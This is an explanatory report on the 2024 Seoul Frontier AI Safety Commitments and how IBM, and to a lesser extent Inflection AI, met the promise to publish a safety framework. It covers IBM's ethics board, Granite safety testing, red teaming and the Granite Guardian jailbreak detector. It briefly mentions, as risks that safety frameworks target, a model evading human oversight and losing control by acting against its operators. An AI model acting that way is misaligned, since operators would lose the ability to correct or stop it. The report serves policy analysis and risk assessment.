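# IBM, Inflection AI and the Seoul promise to publish a frontier safety framework

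## What the Seoul signatories promised

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises by AI companies about the severe risks of their most advanced models. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced them on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, with sixteen companies as signatories. The central promise was to publish a safety framework, a document in which a developer states which severe risks it tests for, at what point such a risk becomes intolerable, and what it then does. The companies had until the next summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, to publish their frameworks, as *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) noted shortly before the deadline.

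The sixteen signatories included IBM, which makes the Granite family of language models, and Inflection AI, a start-up that had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months earlier. Neither had published a dedicated safety framework by December 2025, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the research non-profit METR. Whether they broke a promise depends on exactly what they promised and for which models.

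The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the other fourteen signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. MLex (2025) reported that four more companies, Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined on 7 February 2025, the Friday before the Paris summit. The official publication page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), logs the additions under that date but no departures.

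IBM and Inflection supplied statements for the announcement. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, spoke of "effective regulation coupled with corporate accountability" but did not mention a framework. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection, said he looked forward to "discussing our safety framework alongside other companies at the upcoming France AI summit".

### The promise to publish

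AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the commitments in full. Their opening paragraph contains the promise to publish, or publication duty. In it, the companies commit to develop and deploy their frontier models responsibly, and to "demonstrate" that they have done so by publishing a "safety framework focused on severe risks" before the summit in France. Eight numbered paragraphs then set out the conduct duties, which cover how a company should assess, limit and disclose risks.

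Outsiders can check the promise to publish more easily than the promises about conduct. Publication is a single act with a date, and a web search can confirm it. Most of the promised conduct happens inside the company and has no end date.

Some signatories had little left to do because they already had safety frameworks. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recounts that the Seoul promise drew on those already adopted by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In its announcement, the UK government asked for new frameworks only from companies that did not yet have one.

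The companies do not define "severe risk" in the text. The nearest thing to a definition is in a separate statement that 27 countries and the European Union agreed to on the summit's final day. According to the law firm Freshfields, the governments' examples included a model that helps someone acquire chemical or biological weapons and one that can evade human oversight. The companies were not parties to that statement, so each had to decide for itself which risks its framework would address.

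### Paragraphs I to VIII

In Paragraph I, the companies agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout each model's life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. An assessment should consider what the model can do, the setting in which people will use it, foreseeable misuse, and how well the safeguards work. It should also consider results from outside evaluators and from the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. The wording leaves a good deal open. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) is about what a company should disclose before training begins, and whether to disclose it to the public or only to trusted bodies.

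The rest depends on paragraph II, under which each company sets a threshold at which a severe risk, unless adequately mitigated, counts as intolerable. The company sets this threshold with input from trusted actors, including home governments where appropriate, and monitors how close its models are to it. It must explain how it arrived at the threshold and give specific examples of intolerable situations. The threshold may be based on a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting of use, but it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed it.

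Under paragraph III, the company describes the safeguards that will keep risk below the threshold, such as changing how the model behaves or protecting unreleased weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft. Under paragraph IV, it sets out in advance what it will do if a model reaches the threshold anyway. It continues developing or deploying the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

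An invented example shows how these four paragraphs fit together. Suppose a developer worried about biological weapons decides that the risk is intolerable if biology graduates using its model plan the production of a dangerous virus twice as well as those using a search engine. Before release, it gives one group of volunteers the model and another a search engine, and asks virologists to mark their plans. The group with the model scores two and a half times as high. The developer delays the release, trains the model to refuse such requests, adds a filter that blocks dangerous answers, and repeats the trial. It may release the model if the ratio falls to 1.2, but if the ratio stays above two whatever it tries, it does not release the model and stops working on it. A developer that publishes its model's weights has a harder task, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the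 filter.

The remaining paragraphs cover how the companies will maintain these processes and let others see them. In paragraph V, the companies promise to keep investing in their ability to assess risks, set thresholds and test safeguards, and to contribute to emerging standards and science. In paragraph VI, they promise to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources, and to keep their internal governance under review.

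Paragraph VII requires a company to be publicly transparent about how it carries out the first six paragraphs. The company may withhold information if disclosing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. It should still share the withheld detail with trusted actors such as its home government. Paragraph VIII requires the company to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing its models, the adequacy of its framework and its adherence to that framework. The words "if at all" allow a company to comply by explaining that no outsider takes part.

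Several of these duties require the companies to write something down. They agreed to "set out" thresholds, to "articulate" how they will identify safeguards and to "set out explicit processes" for a breach of those thresholds. Paragraph VIII also refers to the safety framework "as described under I-VI", which ties the contents of the published document to those paragraphs. On that reading, a company that published a careful account of its testing but no threshold or procedure for a breach would have kept only part of its promise.

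The weak point is that the developer chooses the threshold, runs the tests and judges the result. A developer that sets the threshold high enough will never have to stop. Vague wording has a similar effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria and found many commitments too vague for a reader to predict what the company would do or tell whether it had kept its word.

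### A definition that moves

The commitments apply to "frontier AI models or systems only". In a footnote, the signatories define frontier AI as very capable general-purpose models or systems that can do many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models".

The definition compares a model with the best models in existence and sets no threshold for test scores or computing power. Suppose a company signs when its model equals the best in the world, then trains nothing further. If its competitors are well ahead a year later, its model no longer falls under the definition, even though it is as capable as before. The company is then outside the scope of the commitments unless it catches up.

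The definition governments used at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 worked in much the same way. As the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes it, that definition referred to "today's most advanced models" and included narrow systems with dangerous capabilities. The Seoul wording omits both the word "today's" and the narrow systems, so a specialised protein-design model, for example, would fall outside it however dangerous it was.

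There are good reasons to define the frontier relative to the strongest models, since new dangers are likely to appear there first and a fixed numerical cutoff would soon be out of date. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, one of the harms the thresholds are meant to prevent, can still do so after five better models have overtaken it. A trailing developer could therefore have a model that crosses a reasonable threshold without the conduct duties applying to it.

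The signatories also did not say who decides whether a model is at the frontier, how close to the leaders it must come to "match" them, or whether a company with no frontier model must still publish a framework. Such a company has no frontier development to "demonstrate", which suggests that it need not publish. But the companies signed by name, and the UK government announced that they would "each publish safety frameworks", with an exception only for those that already had.

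### Changing course, and leaving

The companies wrote that, because the science is developing, their approaches to the duties in paragraphs I to VIII "may evolve in the future". If that happens, they "will provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates". A company that drops a threshold or replaces its testing method has therefore promised to explain the change publicly.

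The clause covers changes in how a company meets the commitments. It does not cover a company that is sold, stops training large models or no longer wishes to take part. Nor does the rest of the text include a notice period, a withdrawal procedure or an expiry date. Arguably, a company that stops building frontier models has changed its approach completely and should announce the change with reasons. This is an interpretation, though a natural one given the clause's purpose.

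The text also provides for no monitor and no penalty. When Computer Weekly asked the UK's technology department about mandatory rules in May 2024, the department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*). A year later, a member of parliament asked what the government was doing to make signatories honour their commitments. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, answered on 7 July 2025 that "we expect all signatories to the Seoul commitments to stand by their agreements" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). She added that the government's AI Security Institute was discussing frameworks with all major developers, but she named no consequence for a company without one.

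The Midas Project, a civil society group, tracked compliance through its Seoul Commitment Tracker. On 19 February 2025, it announced that most of the original signatories had failed to meet every part of the promise (press release published by Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, 2025). By that November, there were twenty signatories, and eight still had no framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Public embarrassment is the only sanction available, and it works best on companies that get public attention.

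### The White House commitments of 2023

IBM and Inflection had both already made a similar promise to the US government. Inflection was one of seven companies that agreed to voluntary commitments in July 2023. IBM was one of eight that joined on 12 September, as Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) reported. The July and September versions have the same eight headings, from testing models for dangerous capabilities to research on societal risks. The Seoul signatories repeated all eight, in the same order, as "current best practices" that they would also implement.

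The White House changed the scope between the two rounds. The July wording below comes from its *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), and the September wording comes from its *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023).

| | July 2023 | September 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joined | Inflection and six others | IBM and seven others | Both, with fourteen others |
| Models in scope | "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" | more powerful than the "current most advanced model produced by the company" | those that "match or exceed" the most advanced models |
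| Duration | until regulation covers substantially the same issues | the same | none stated |

Suppose the best model in the industry scores 100 and a company's own best scores 60. If the company builds a model that scores 70, the new model is in scope under the September wording, because it beats the company's previous best, but not under the July or Seoul wording. If the new model scores exactly 100, it is in scope under the September and Seoul wordings but not under the July wording, which requires a model to surpass the frontier.

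The September promise is therefore the most demanding of the three for a company behind the leaders. IBM accepted duties that applied again each time it improved on its own best model, regardless of how that model compared with the rest of the industry's. Inflection signed the July version, which applied only to a model stronger than any then on the market, including GPT-4. The White House did not state in the September document whether the new scope also applied to the seven companies from July.

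The companies also intended their two promises to the White House to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, whereas the Seoul text has no end point. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the commitments remained in place after the withdrawal of President Biden's executive order on AI. They also found that, as with the Seoul promise, nobody had created a mechanism to monitor implementation.

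Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence in what the companies had published up to the end of 2024. IBM met 53.3% of the indicators, almost exactly the average for the sixteen companies they scored, and Inflection met 36.7%. Both scored zero on the security of model weights. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that protected its weights well but didn't disclose it would score the same as one that did nothing.

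## IBM's answer and the ethics board behind it

IBM answered the Seoul promise on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, with a newsroom post, *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025). Its full title ends with "IBM's AI Safety and Governance Framework", but the post summarises existing programmes and does not come with a separate document of that name.

IBM refers to Seoul only in the opening sentences, where it says that it signed the commitments and is publishing "more details" on how its governance framework and organisational culture support responsible AI and align with the commitments' "core objectives". It does not list those objectives or connect any of its practices to a numbered paragraph of the Seoul text. Claiming to align with the objectives is weaker than claiming to comply with the terms, since a company can share the commitments' aims without having set a threshold.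 IBM writes of mitigating "a wide spectrum of risks" but does not mention severe risks or thresholds.

IBM names three cornerstones of its approach: its Principles for Trust and Transparency, its Pillars of Trustworthy AI (qualities such as fairness and robustness) and its AI Ethics Governance Framework. It also cites its Integrated Governance Program, which it says has improved its tracking of where its data and models come from. The only document it offers for download is the *Responsible Use Guide* for its Granite models, published in October 2024.

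In much of the remaining text, IBM argues for open-source AI on the grounds that outsiders are more likely to find and fix a model's vulnerabilities when they can examine it. IBM then lists ten "recent highlights", including a set of models that detect risky prompts and responses, a standard for recording the origin of data, and the AI Alliance, which it founded with Meta in 2023.

Most of this was in place before IBM signed in May 2024. The company announced the Principles in 2018, described the governance framework in late 2023, and described the Integrated Governance Program in March 2024. The Granite guide came after the summit.

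### From the framework to the board

IBM does not name its AI Ethics Board in the post, so a reader has to open another document to find it. One connection is the AI Ethics Governance Framework, which IBM describes in an article as consisting of four roles within the company, one of which is the board. Another is the Granite guide, where IBM places the board "at the center" of its commitment to trust.

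According to Fortune (2021), the board grew out of the work of Francesca Rossi, who joined IBM in 2015 as its global leader for AI ethics and gathered 40 colleagues to start the process. IBM's five-year report on the board (2024) gives 2019 as the founding year, but Euronews' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), a Reuters report on the ethics panels of three technology companies, dates IBM's committee to 2018.

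Rossi co-chaired the board with Christina Montgomery, the privacy officer who supplied IBM's statement for the Seoul announcement. Montgomery has since moved to General Motors, according to her profile at NACD, an association of company directors (*Christina Montgomery*). Rossi now co-chairs the board with Betsy Greytok, whose title in September 2025 was associate general counsel for responsible technology, according to her Gartner conference page (*Betsy Greytok*).

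Reuters reported in 2021 that about 20 department leaders sat on the board. The members quoted in IBM's five-year report are all IBM employees, and they include the general manager for data and AI software products, a senior researcher, the chief sustainability officer and a policy executive. This range of jobs gives the board both technical and legal knowledge, but it also means that some members help run the businesses whose projects the board reviews.

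In the Reuters report, rights activists objected to all such panels, arguing that companies should not make decisions with wide social consequences on their own and that an internal committee cannot be truly independent. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe said that transparent and independent company committees might be better than any other solution, but he did not think they were realistic.

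The Policy Advisory Committee, a group of IBM's most senior leaders, oversees the board and helps set the company's strategy and risk tolerance, according to IBM. Risk tolerance is the closest thing in this structure to a Seoul threshold, but IBM's description does not include the level of risk the committee accepts.

The focal points sit below the board. They are employees in each business unit who are trained in AI ethics and deal with concerns first. IBM also has privacy and AI leads in the units, a volunteer network that promotes the company's principles, and a project office that helps set the board's agenda. Santa Clara University's *3 lessons from IBM on designing responsible, ethical AI* explains that IBM has these layers because one central board could not oversee more than 345,000 employees in over 175 countries.

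### How a proposed use reaches the board

IBM calls its review procedure the Tech Ethics Use Case Assessment. Reed's *What should an AI ethics governance framework look like?* summarises the steps from a case study by the research firm Gartner. If a project raises an ethical issue, the focal point in the unit that wants to build or sell it starts an assessment, deals with low-risk cases locally and sends higher-risk cases to the board with a formal risk assessment. IBM also keeps a list of uses that always require the board's approval.

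If a retailer asked IBM for software to rank job applicants, the focal point would ask what data the software will learn from, who will use it and where, and whether someone could use it for a different, harmful purpose. The focal point would also check privacy law, the board's earlier decisions on similar projects and IBM's ethical principles. Because the software could unfairly deny people jobs, the focal point would probably refer the case to the board. The board might then refuse the project, or approve it on condition that IBM tests the rankings for racial bias and the retailer has a person review every rejection.

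Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a client asked IBM to customise facial-recognition technology to detect fevers and face coverings. Montgomery told Reuters that the board declined. Its members concluded that manual checks would be enough and would intrude less on privacy, because they would not involve keeping photographs for an AI database.

Euronews adds that IBM announced the end of its face-recognition service six months later, but that interval is hard to reconcile with the record. AIwire's *IBM Halts Facial Recognition Sales* (2020) gives 8 June 2020 as the date of the letter in which IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told members of Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. The pandemic had not begun six months before that date, so if Reuters meant this letter, the board must have turned the client down at most a few months before it. The letter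 covered a whole line of products, not just the single request the board had rejected.

IBM gives less detail about who can overrule whom. The board decides the cases that focal points refer to it, and the Policy Advisory Committee oversees the board, so the committee can presumably overrule it. In the five-year report, IBM does not describe an appeal procedure or mention a case in which the committee reversed the board or a business unit contested a refusal.

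The same report contains no count of cases reviewed, changed or refused, so outsiders cannot tell from it how often the board refuses a project. According to IBM (2023), however, the results of the board's reviews are available to all employees, which gives focal points precedents to work from.

A focal point, who works in the unit whose project is under review, first decides whether the risk is high enough to involve the board. Certain listed uses always need approval, but any other project may never reach the board if the focal point considers it harmless.

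### The Integrated Governance Program

The Integrated Governance Program, the administrative system around these reviews, began as privacy compliance. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) obliged IBM to replace its local privacy procedures with a global procedure, and IBM ran a three-year programme to prepare for the May 2018 enforcement deadline. It later built the Privacy and AI Management System, a company-wide record of its software and business processes, and upgraded it in late 2022 to cover AI.

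IBM's *Building trust in AI*, a case study from March 2024, explains how the system works. When a unit puts an AI system into production, IBM enters it in the central record and assesses its risks. The software then monitors the system for fairness, quality and drift, the loss of accuracy when real-world data stops resembling the training data. When a new law comes in, staff add its requirements and the software generates a list of tasks for the people responsible for each system. IBM was tracking more than 5,500 applications and processes this way. It had taken about 12 months to set up its tracking for the GDPR, and said it could now launch a comparable programme in as little as six weeks.

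IBM then brought four kinds of work together under the Integrated Governance Program: privacy, AI systems, ethics reviews of proposed uses, and requests to clear data for use. Brown writes in *Four strategic shifts to supercharge value creation with your AI governance program* that the privacy office, the data office, the regulatory lawyers and the board designed the program jointly.

Data clearance directly affects IBM's models, because staff can complete the review before anyone trains a model on the data. IBM estimates in *Accelerating innovation through centralized AI governance* that better records of data origin helped cut the processing time for clearance requests by 58% for third-party data and 62% for its own. The same page gives two figures for the number of data sets and models approved for possible reuse, more than 1,000 and more than 2,000.

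In a case study by its privacy office, IBM (2023) describes Ethics by Design, a method that the board sponsors and the company enforces through a corporate directive. Owners of IBM's internal systems must also complete a questionnaire with evidence of how they followed the method. For example, IBM applied it to its own personnel software, which had to meet New York City's Local Law 144 on automated hiring tools.

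These accounts come almost entirely from IBM, which sells the software the program runs on. Brown writes that the company uses itself as "Client Zero", testing products it then offers to customers. The figures are plausible, but they are sales material and mostly measure speed and coverage. They do not show how often the program found or stopped a harmful system.

Organisations often build AI oversight on their privacy department. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Fuelle and Sentinella, 2025) reports a survey of more than 670 people, in which 22% said that the privacy function had the main responsibility for AI governance at their organisation, the same share as for legal and compliance. Privacy work requires a company to record what systems it has, what data they use and whom they affect, and these records also help with bias or unlicensed training data. But finding out whether a language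 model can help someone produce a pathogen takes specialist testing. The report's case study of IBM mentions such testing only in a prediction that demand will grow for skills in red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

One place where the Seoul commitments could have entered IBM's routine controls is the program's "AI Baseline", a list of common principles that IBM draws from regulations and voluntary commitments, with contributions from the board. The five-year report does not identify which voluntary commitments IBM used.

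### A new name and a wider remit

IBM has since renamed the AI Ethics Board the IBM Responsible Technology Board, according to the company's article on the board's first five years. IBM still used the old name in its November 2024 report and was using the new one in 2025.

On its current responsible technology page, IBM describes the board's mission as providing governance, standards and practical application of principles for AI and emerging technologies such as quantum computing. The board had looked beyond ordinary software before the change. In 2021, Montgomery told Reuters that it had begun to discuss implants and wearables that connect computers to brains, and the danger that hackers might use them to manipulate people's thoughts.

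IBM now groups its principles for AI under four pillars: transparency, fairness and human value alignment, robustness, and privacy. Under robustness, it asks that systems cope with cybersecurity threats and the unpredictable behaviour of other AI systems, and under fairness and value alignment, that they avoid "executing harmful actions". A developer could apply these broad aims to a model as well as to a client's project, but IBM's page gives no tests or limits for them.

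As of July 2026, the page does not mention the Seoul commitments. The article on the board's first five years lists a Seoul AI Business Pledge among the voluntary commitments companies face, but that is a separate pledge.

### Reviewing a use and reviewing a model

When the board considered the fever-detection request, it knew the client, the stated purpose and whose privacy was at stake. In a review of a model's dangerous capabilities, testers instead look for what anyone could do with the model, including people who intend harm, by trying to make the model do it. A model that gives useful help with a biological weapon is dangerous whichever company IBM had in mind as a customer. Paragraph I of the Seoul commitments calls for both kinds of review.

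IBM's accounts show the board reviewing uses of AI. The questions in its assessment concern a particular project, as does the only refusal described in detail. John Thomas, a board member who led IBM's solution architects, wrote in IBM's *Balancing innovation and trust* that the board's primary role for his teams was to oversee the AI solutions they built for clients.

The board could review more than individual projects, since IBM gives it authority over research and products as well as policies and services. The board also wrote a white paper on the risks of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as chatbots. IBM turned the paper into its AI Risk Atlas, a catalogue of more than 60 risks. But the atlas comes with a questionnaire for identifying the risks relevant to a given use, so here too the review is of a project. In IBM Research's *IBM reaffirms its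 commitment to the Rome Call for AI ethics*, the company says the board's approach is present in the Granite models, but doesn't describe a test the board ordered or a release it delayed.

Microsoft's ethics panel came closer to reviewing a technology itself, according to the same Reuters report. Its members spent more than two years debating software that could reproduce a person's voice from a short sample. They eventually allowed its release with restrictions on every customer, including proof that the person had consented to the copying.

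Reviews of individual uses are valuable. The board had a good reason to turn down a fever-detecting camera, which would have passed any test for help with weapons. IBM also sells much of its AI to companies and governments under contract, so it often knows who the user is and can attach conditions. It loses that advantage when it publishes a model's weights. In May 2024, the same month it signed the Seoul commitments, IBM released a family of Granite models as open source. Someone who downloads one needs no contract with IBM and has no contact with a focal point, so any protection against misuse has to come from the training and testing IBM did before the release.

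## What IBM documents about its Granite models

IBM describes that training and testing in the *Responsible Use Guide*, which it published with the Granite 3.0 models. IBM wrote the guide for executives, product managers and developers who want to build on open models. In *IBM Unveils Granite 3.0 AI Models With Focus on Transparency and Safety*, Kate Soule, then program director for IBM's data and model factory, cited the guide as part of the company's openness about training data.

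IBM divides the making of a Granite model into four steps: data preparation, training and alignment, evaluation and vulnerability screening, and feedback. Any of these steps could reveal a reason to hold a model back, but IBM does not say in the guide what result would make it do that.

### Preparing the data and training the model

IBM (2024) announced at the release of Granite 3.0 that it had trained the models on more than 12 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 12 natural languages and 116 programming languages. For each data set, IBM records the source and owner, how and when it obtained the data, where the data originated and what licence applies. It excludes websites known to distribute pirated material.

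Reviewers then decide whether to clear a data set, based on the legal position, the planned purpose, any restrictions on use, and whether the data contains personal information. If they approve it, staff add it to a catalogue that the training team can draw from. Software then filters out hate, abuse, profanity, pirated content, and malware in code.

Clearance is a real check on which data sets go into the model, but it does not hold back the model itself. A developer worried about biological weapons could also filter out technical papers on making viruses more dangerous. IBM refers to "many other forms of undesirable content" but does not mention filtering out such papers.

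IBM first pre-trains Granite to continue a text. It then fine-tunes the model on prompts paired with suitable answers, to teach it to follow instructions. The last stage is reinforcement learning. A second model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, scores Granite's answers, and IBM trains Granite to score higher. IBM runs small experiments to find the best mixture of general English, code, mathematics and safety examples.

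Many of the safety examples are synthetic. Staff write "seeds", each a risky request with a response, and software generates new examples from them. IBM sorts the seeds into seven categories:

- malicious use, including illegal activity and violent extremism
- security and operational risks
- sensitive and personal information
- discrimination
- societal risks, such as disinformation and voter suppression
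- conversations that touch on mental health, child harm or self-harm
- undesirable requests involving images or other media.

Requests for help with a weapon would fit under malicious use, so Granite has probably learned to refuse some of them. But refusal training does not measure how much a model could help someone who gets past the refusal. Because the weights are open, users can also retrain the model until it stops refusing. IBM gives no minimum refusal rate that a model must reach before the next step.

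### Testing and feedback

IBM tests a model repeatedly during training, using an internal system called FM-eval. The early checks are quick and show whether training is on course. Later rounds use more data sets and differently worded prompts, and the complete evaluation adds tests for harmfulness, robustness and privacy. Human reviewers then question the finished model to look for weaknesses.

IBM has published three of its sets of test questions. AttaQ contains 1,402 adversarial questions about deception, discrimination, harmful information, substance abuse, sexual content, personal information and violence. ProvoQ has 2,705 provocative questions that link minority groups in the United States to stigmas. SocialStigmaQA uses about 10,000 prompts describing simple social situations to test for bias related to 93 stigmas.

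Red teams also attack the models. An outside company, unnamed in the guide, runs automated attacks. Selected employees can probe unreleased versions in a restricted environment, and volunteers from around the company look for further weaknesses. IBM does not publish the results in the guide.

In its German press release for Granite 3.0, IBM reported that the 8-billion-parameter model beat models from Meta and Mistral in every safety category of AttaQ. A weak model could also rank first if the others were weaker. Without a pass mark, a reader cannot tell what score would have delayed the release.

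IBM also claimed in that press release that the model led open-source models of similar size, on average, in cybersecurity tasks, tool use and answering from retrieved documents. IBM presented cybersecurity skill as a benefit to business customers. In a test for severe risk, the developer would measure how much the model helps an attacker, and a high score would be a reason for caution. The same skill can matter in both tests because a model that is good at finding software flaws can help people repair or exploit them.

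In the feedback step, IBM collects reports from users, ranks them and uses them to improve the models. Requests for new skills go through the same process as safety complaints. IBM has since worked with the security company HackerOne to set up a bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding faults. Feedback can improve the next version of an open model, but IBM cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. IBM does not say in the guide what kind of report would lead it to withdraw a model.

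### Granite Guardian

IBM acknowledges in the guide that its safeguards will not remove all risk, and recommends that customers use several layers of protection. One layer it offers is Granite Guardian, a family of open models that screen a language model's prompts and answers. Guardian works with any language model, including those of IBM's competitors.

A company can use Guardian to screen messages to its customer-service chatbot. The company's software passes each customer message to Guardian with an instruction to check for a particular risk, such as violence. Guardian outputs "Yes" if it detects the risk and "No" if it does not. The software can then block the message or let it through, and can check the chatbot's replies in the same way.

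The 2024 versions of Guardian detect:

- social bias, hate and toxic language
- profanity, violence and sexual content
- unethical behaviour
- jailbreaking, or attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards
- ungrounded answers, which the source material does not support
- retrieved documents that do not bear on the question, and answers that do not address it.

IBM built Guardian by further training ordinary Granite models on data labeled by people of varied social and economic backgrounds and on synthetic examples that older Granite models generated from red-team findings. The main versions have 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. IBM also offers a 38-million-parameter detector of hate, abuse and profanity for uses that need a very fast response.

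According to *Granite Guardian* (2024), users can set their own threshold for the probability of a risk. A children's homework site might block any message with more than a 10% probability of violent content, while a publisher of crime novels might choose 80%. Unlike Seoul thresholds, these are chosen by the customer and apply to individual messages rather than a whole model.

IBM states on its current page about Granite's safety, *Granite trust, safety and security*, that Guardian models hold six of the top ten places on GuardBench, a leaderboard for models that detect harmful content, hallucinations and jailbreaks. This is strong evidence that Guardian compares well with other filters, but a ranking does not show how many harmful messages a filter misses.

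IBM's researchers trained and tested the 2024 models on English. *Granite Guardian* warns that adversarial attacks could produce unexpected or harmful results. Guardian has no standard category for biological or chemical weapons. A customer could write one but would have to test whether it works.

### The AI Risk Atlas and severe risks

Guardian covers many of the harms in IBM's AI Risk Atlas. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) explains that IBM sorts the Atlas by where a risk originates: in training data, during inference (when the model is running), in the output, in non-technical matters such as law, or in the behaviour of AI agents. IBM also labels each risk as traditional, amplified by generative AI, or new.

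According to *AI Risk Atlas* (2025), IBM has built open-source tools, called Risk Atlas Nexus, that connect the Atlas to other catalogues and help companies write risk questionnaires. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) ranks the Atlas among the most "operationally serious" published frameworks, although that paper's own catalogue is now part of Nexus. The paper also objects that a catalogue organized by stage of development is harder to match to legal requirements, because regulators group risks by type of harm.

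Severe risks are also hard to find in the guide. At the end, IBM lists 39 risks in a table, seven of which concern intellectual property. One, "dangerous use", concerns weapons, with the example of "creating plans to develop weapons or malware". Another covers running harmful code written by a model. IBM does not name biological weapons, chemical weapons or loss of control anywhere in the guide.

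Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it, would fit best in the Atlas's category for agents. IBM did not list that category when it described the Atlas in the guide. Even a full Atlas entry would only give developers a risk to consider. To turn "dangerous use" into a Seoul threshold, IBM would have to say how much help with a weapon is too much and how it would measure that help.

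The guide, IBM's current safety page and the announcement of its newest language models report no tests for loss of control or for help with biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks. IBM may have included such tests in a technical report or kept the results private. It may also have judged the tests unnecessary for small models, since every Granite 3.0 model could run on a single graphics processor.

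AttaQ comes closest, because its questions about violence and harmful information could include some about weapons. But it measures only how readily a model gives harmful-sounding answers, which can be useless in practice.

### The newest language models

IBM released Granite 4.2, its newest family of language models, on 25 August 2026 (van Weelie, 2026, *IBM releases Granite 4.2*). The three models have 3 billion, 8 billion and 30 billion parameters. They reason step by step before answering, and IBM designed them to run agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. The largest model scored 57% in IBM's own run of SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models fix bugs in real software.

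*Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents* describes how IBM trained the three models. IBM used reinforcement learning to train all three in mathematics, science, coding, reasoning and tool use. It then trained the two larger models on longer tasks, such as software engineering, command-line work and searching for information. IBM also trained the models on a trillion tokens of synthetic code.

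IBM reports no safety test results in that announcement. It says it is working with a company called Hirundo on machine unlearning, a way of removing unwanted behaviour from a finished model without retraining it from scratch. IBM describes this as future work, so it would not change copies that users have already downloaded. The licence allows users to alter the models and use them commercially.

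Readers have to go to the general page on Granite for safety information. IBM says there that it trains Granite to follow a safety policy and a risk taxonomy, and that the models beat similar ones on "core safety benchmarks", but it gives no scores. The red teaming is more advanced than in the 2024 guide. IBM's open-source ARES software now attacks the models with single prompts and over several turns, adapting as the conversation goes on. IBM also signs its models cryptographically so users can check that a copy is genuine.

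Granite has also earned certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, after what IBM describes as a months-long external audit of its development process. The audit gives customers some independent assurance about how IBM manages its work. The standard covers an organisation's management system, so certification does not establish that a particular model is safe to release.

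### A score of 95 for transparency

IBM discloses much more about how it makes its models than about when it would refuse to release them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence of what IBM discloses about making its models. It scored thirteen companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using each company's flagship model, which for IBM was Granite 3.3.

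Of the 100 indicators, 34 cover the resources used to build a model, such as data, labour, computing power and energy. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks, safeguards and release. The remaining 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model, which uses the company forbids and how it handles incidents.

IBM scored 95 out of 100, the highest total since the index began in 2023. It earned all 34 points for resources, 28 of 30 for the model and 33 of 36 for use. The average score was about 41. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta scored between 26 and 46, Amazon scored 39, and xAI scored 14. The table shows the share of available points that IBM and five leading developers earned in some of the main areas.

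| Area | IBM | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired its data | 100% | 25% | 33% | 8% | 33% | 0% |
| Computing power and energy | 100% | 0% | 11% | 0% | 22% | 11% |
| Risks | 100% | 60% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Safeguards in the model | 80% | 80% | 40% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Release | 100% | 75% | 88% | 63% | 50% | 50% |

IBM's lead is largest on data and computing power. On safeguards, Anthropic and OpenAI match it.

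IBM was the only company to name the sources of its licensed data, and the only one to release code for training and running its model. It put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million: $4 million for processing data and $2 million each for preliminary experiments, the final pre-training run and post-training. It was also the only company to publish a risk evaluation that outsiders can reproduce.

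The scoring favours companies that cooperate. IBM and six others wrote their own reports for the researchers, who compiled reports on the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, from public information. All thirteen could then respond to their initial scores, which rose by almost ten points on average. A company can also earn some points by explaining that another party holds the information. These rules may widen IBM's lead, but they could hardly account for a gap of about 50 points.

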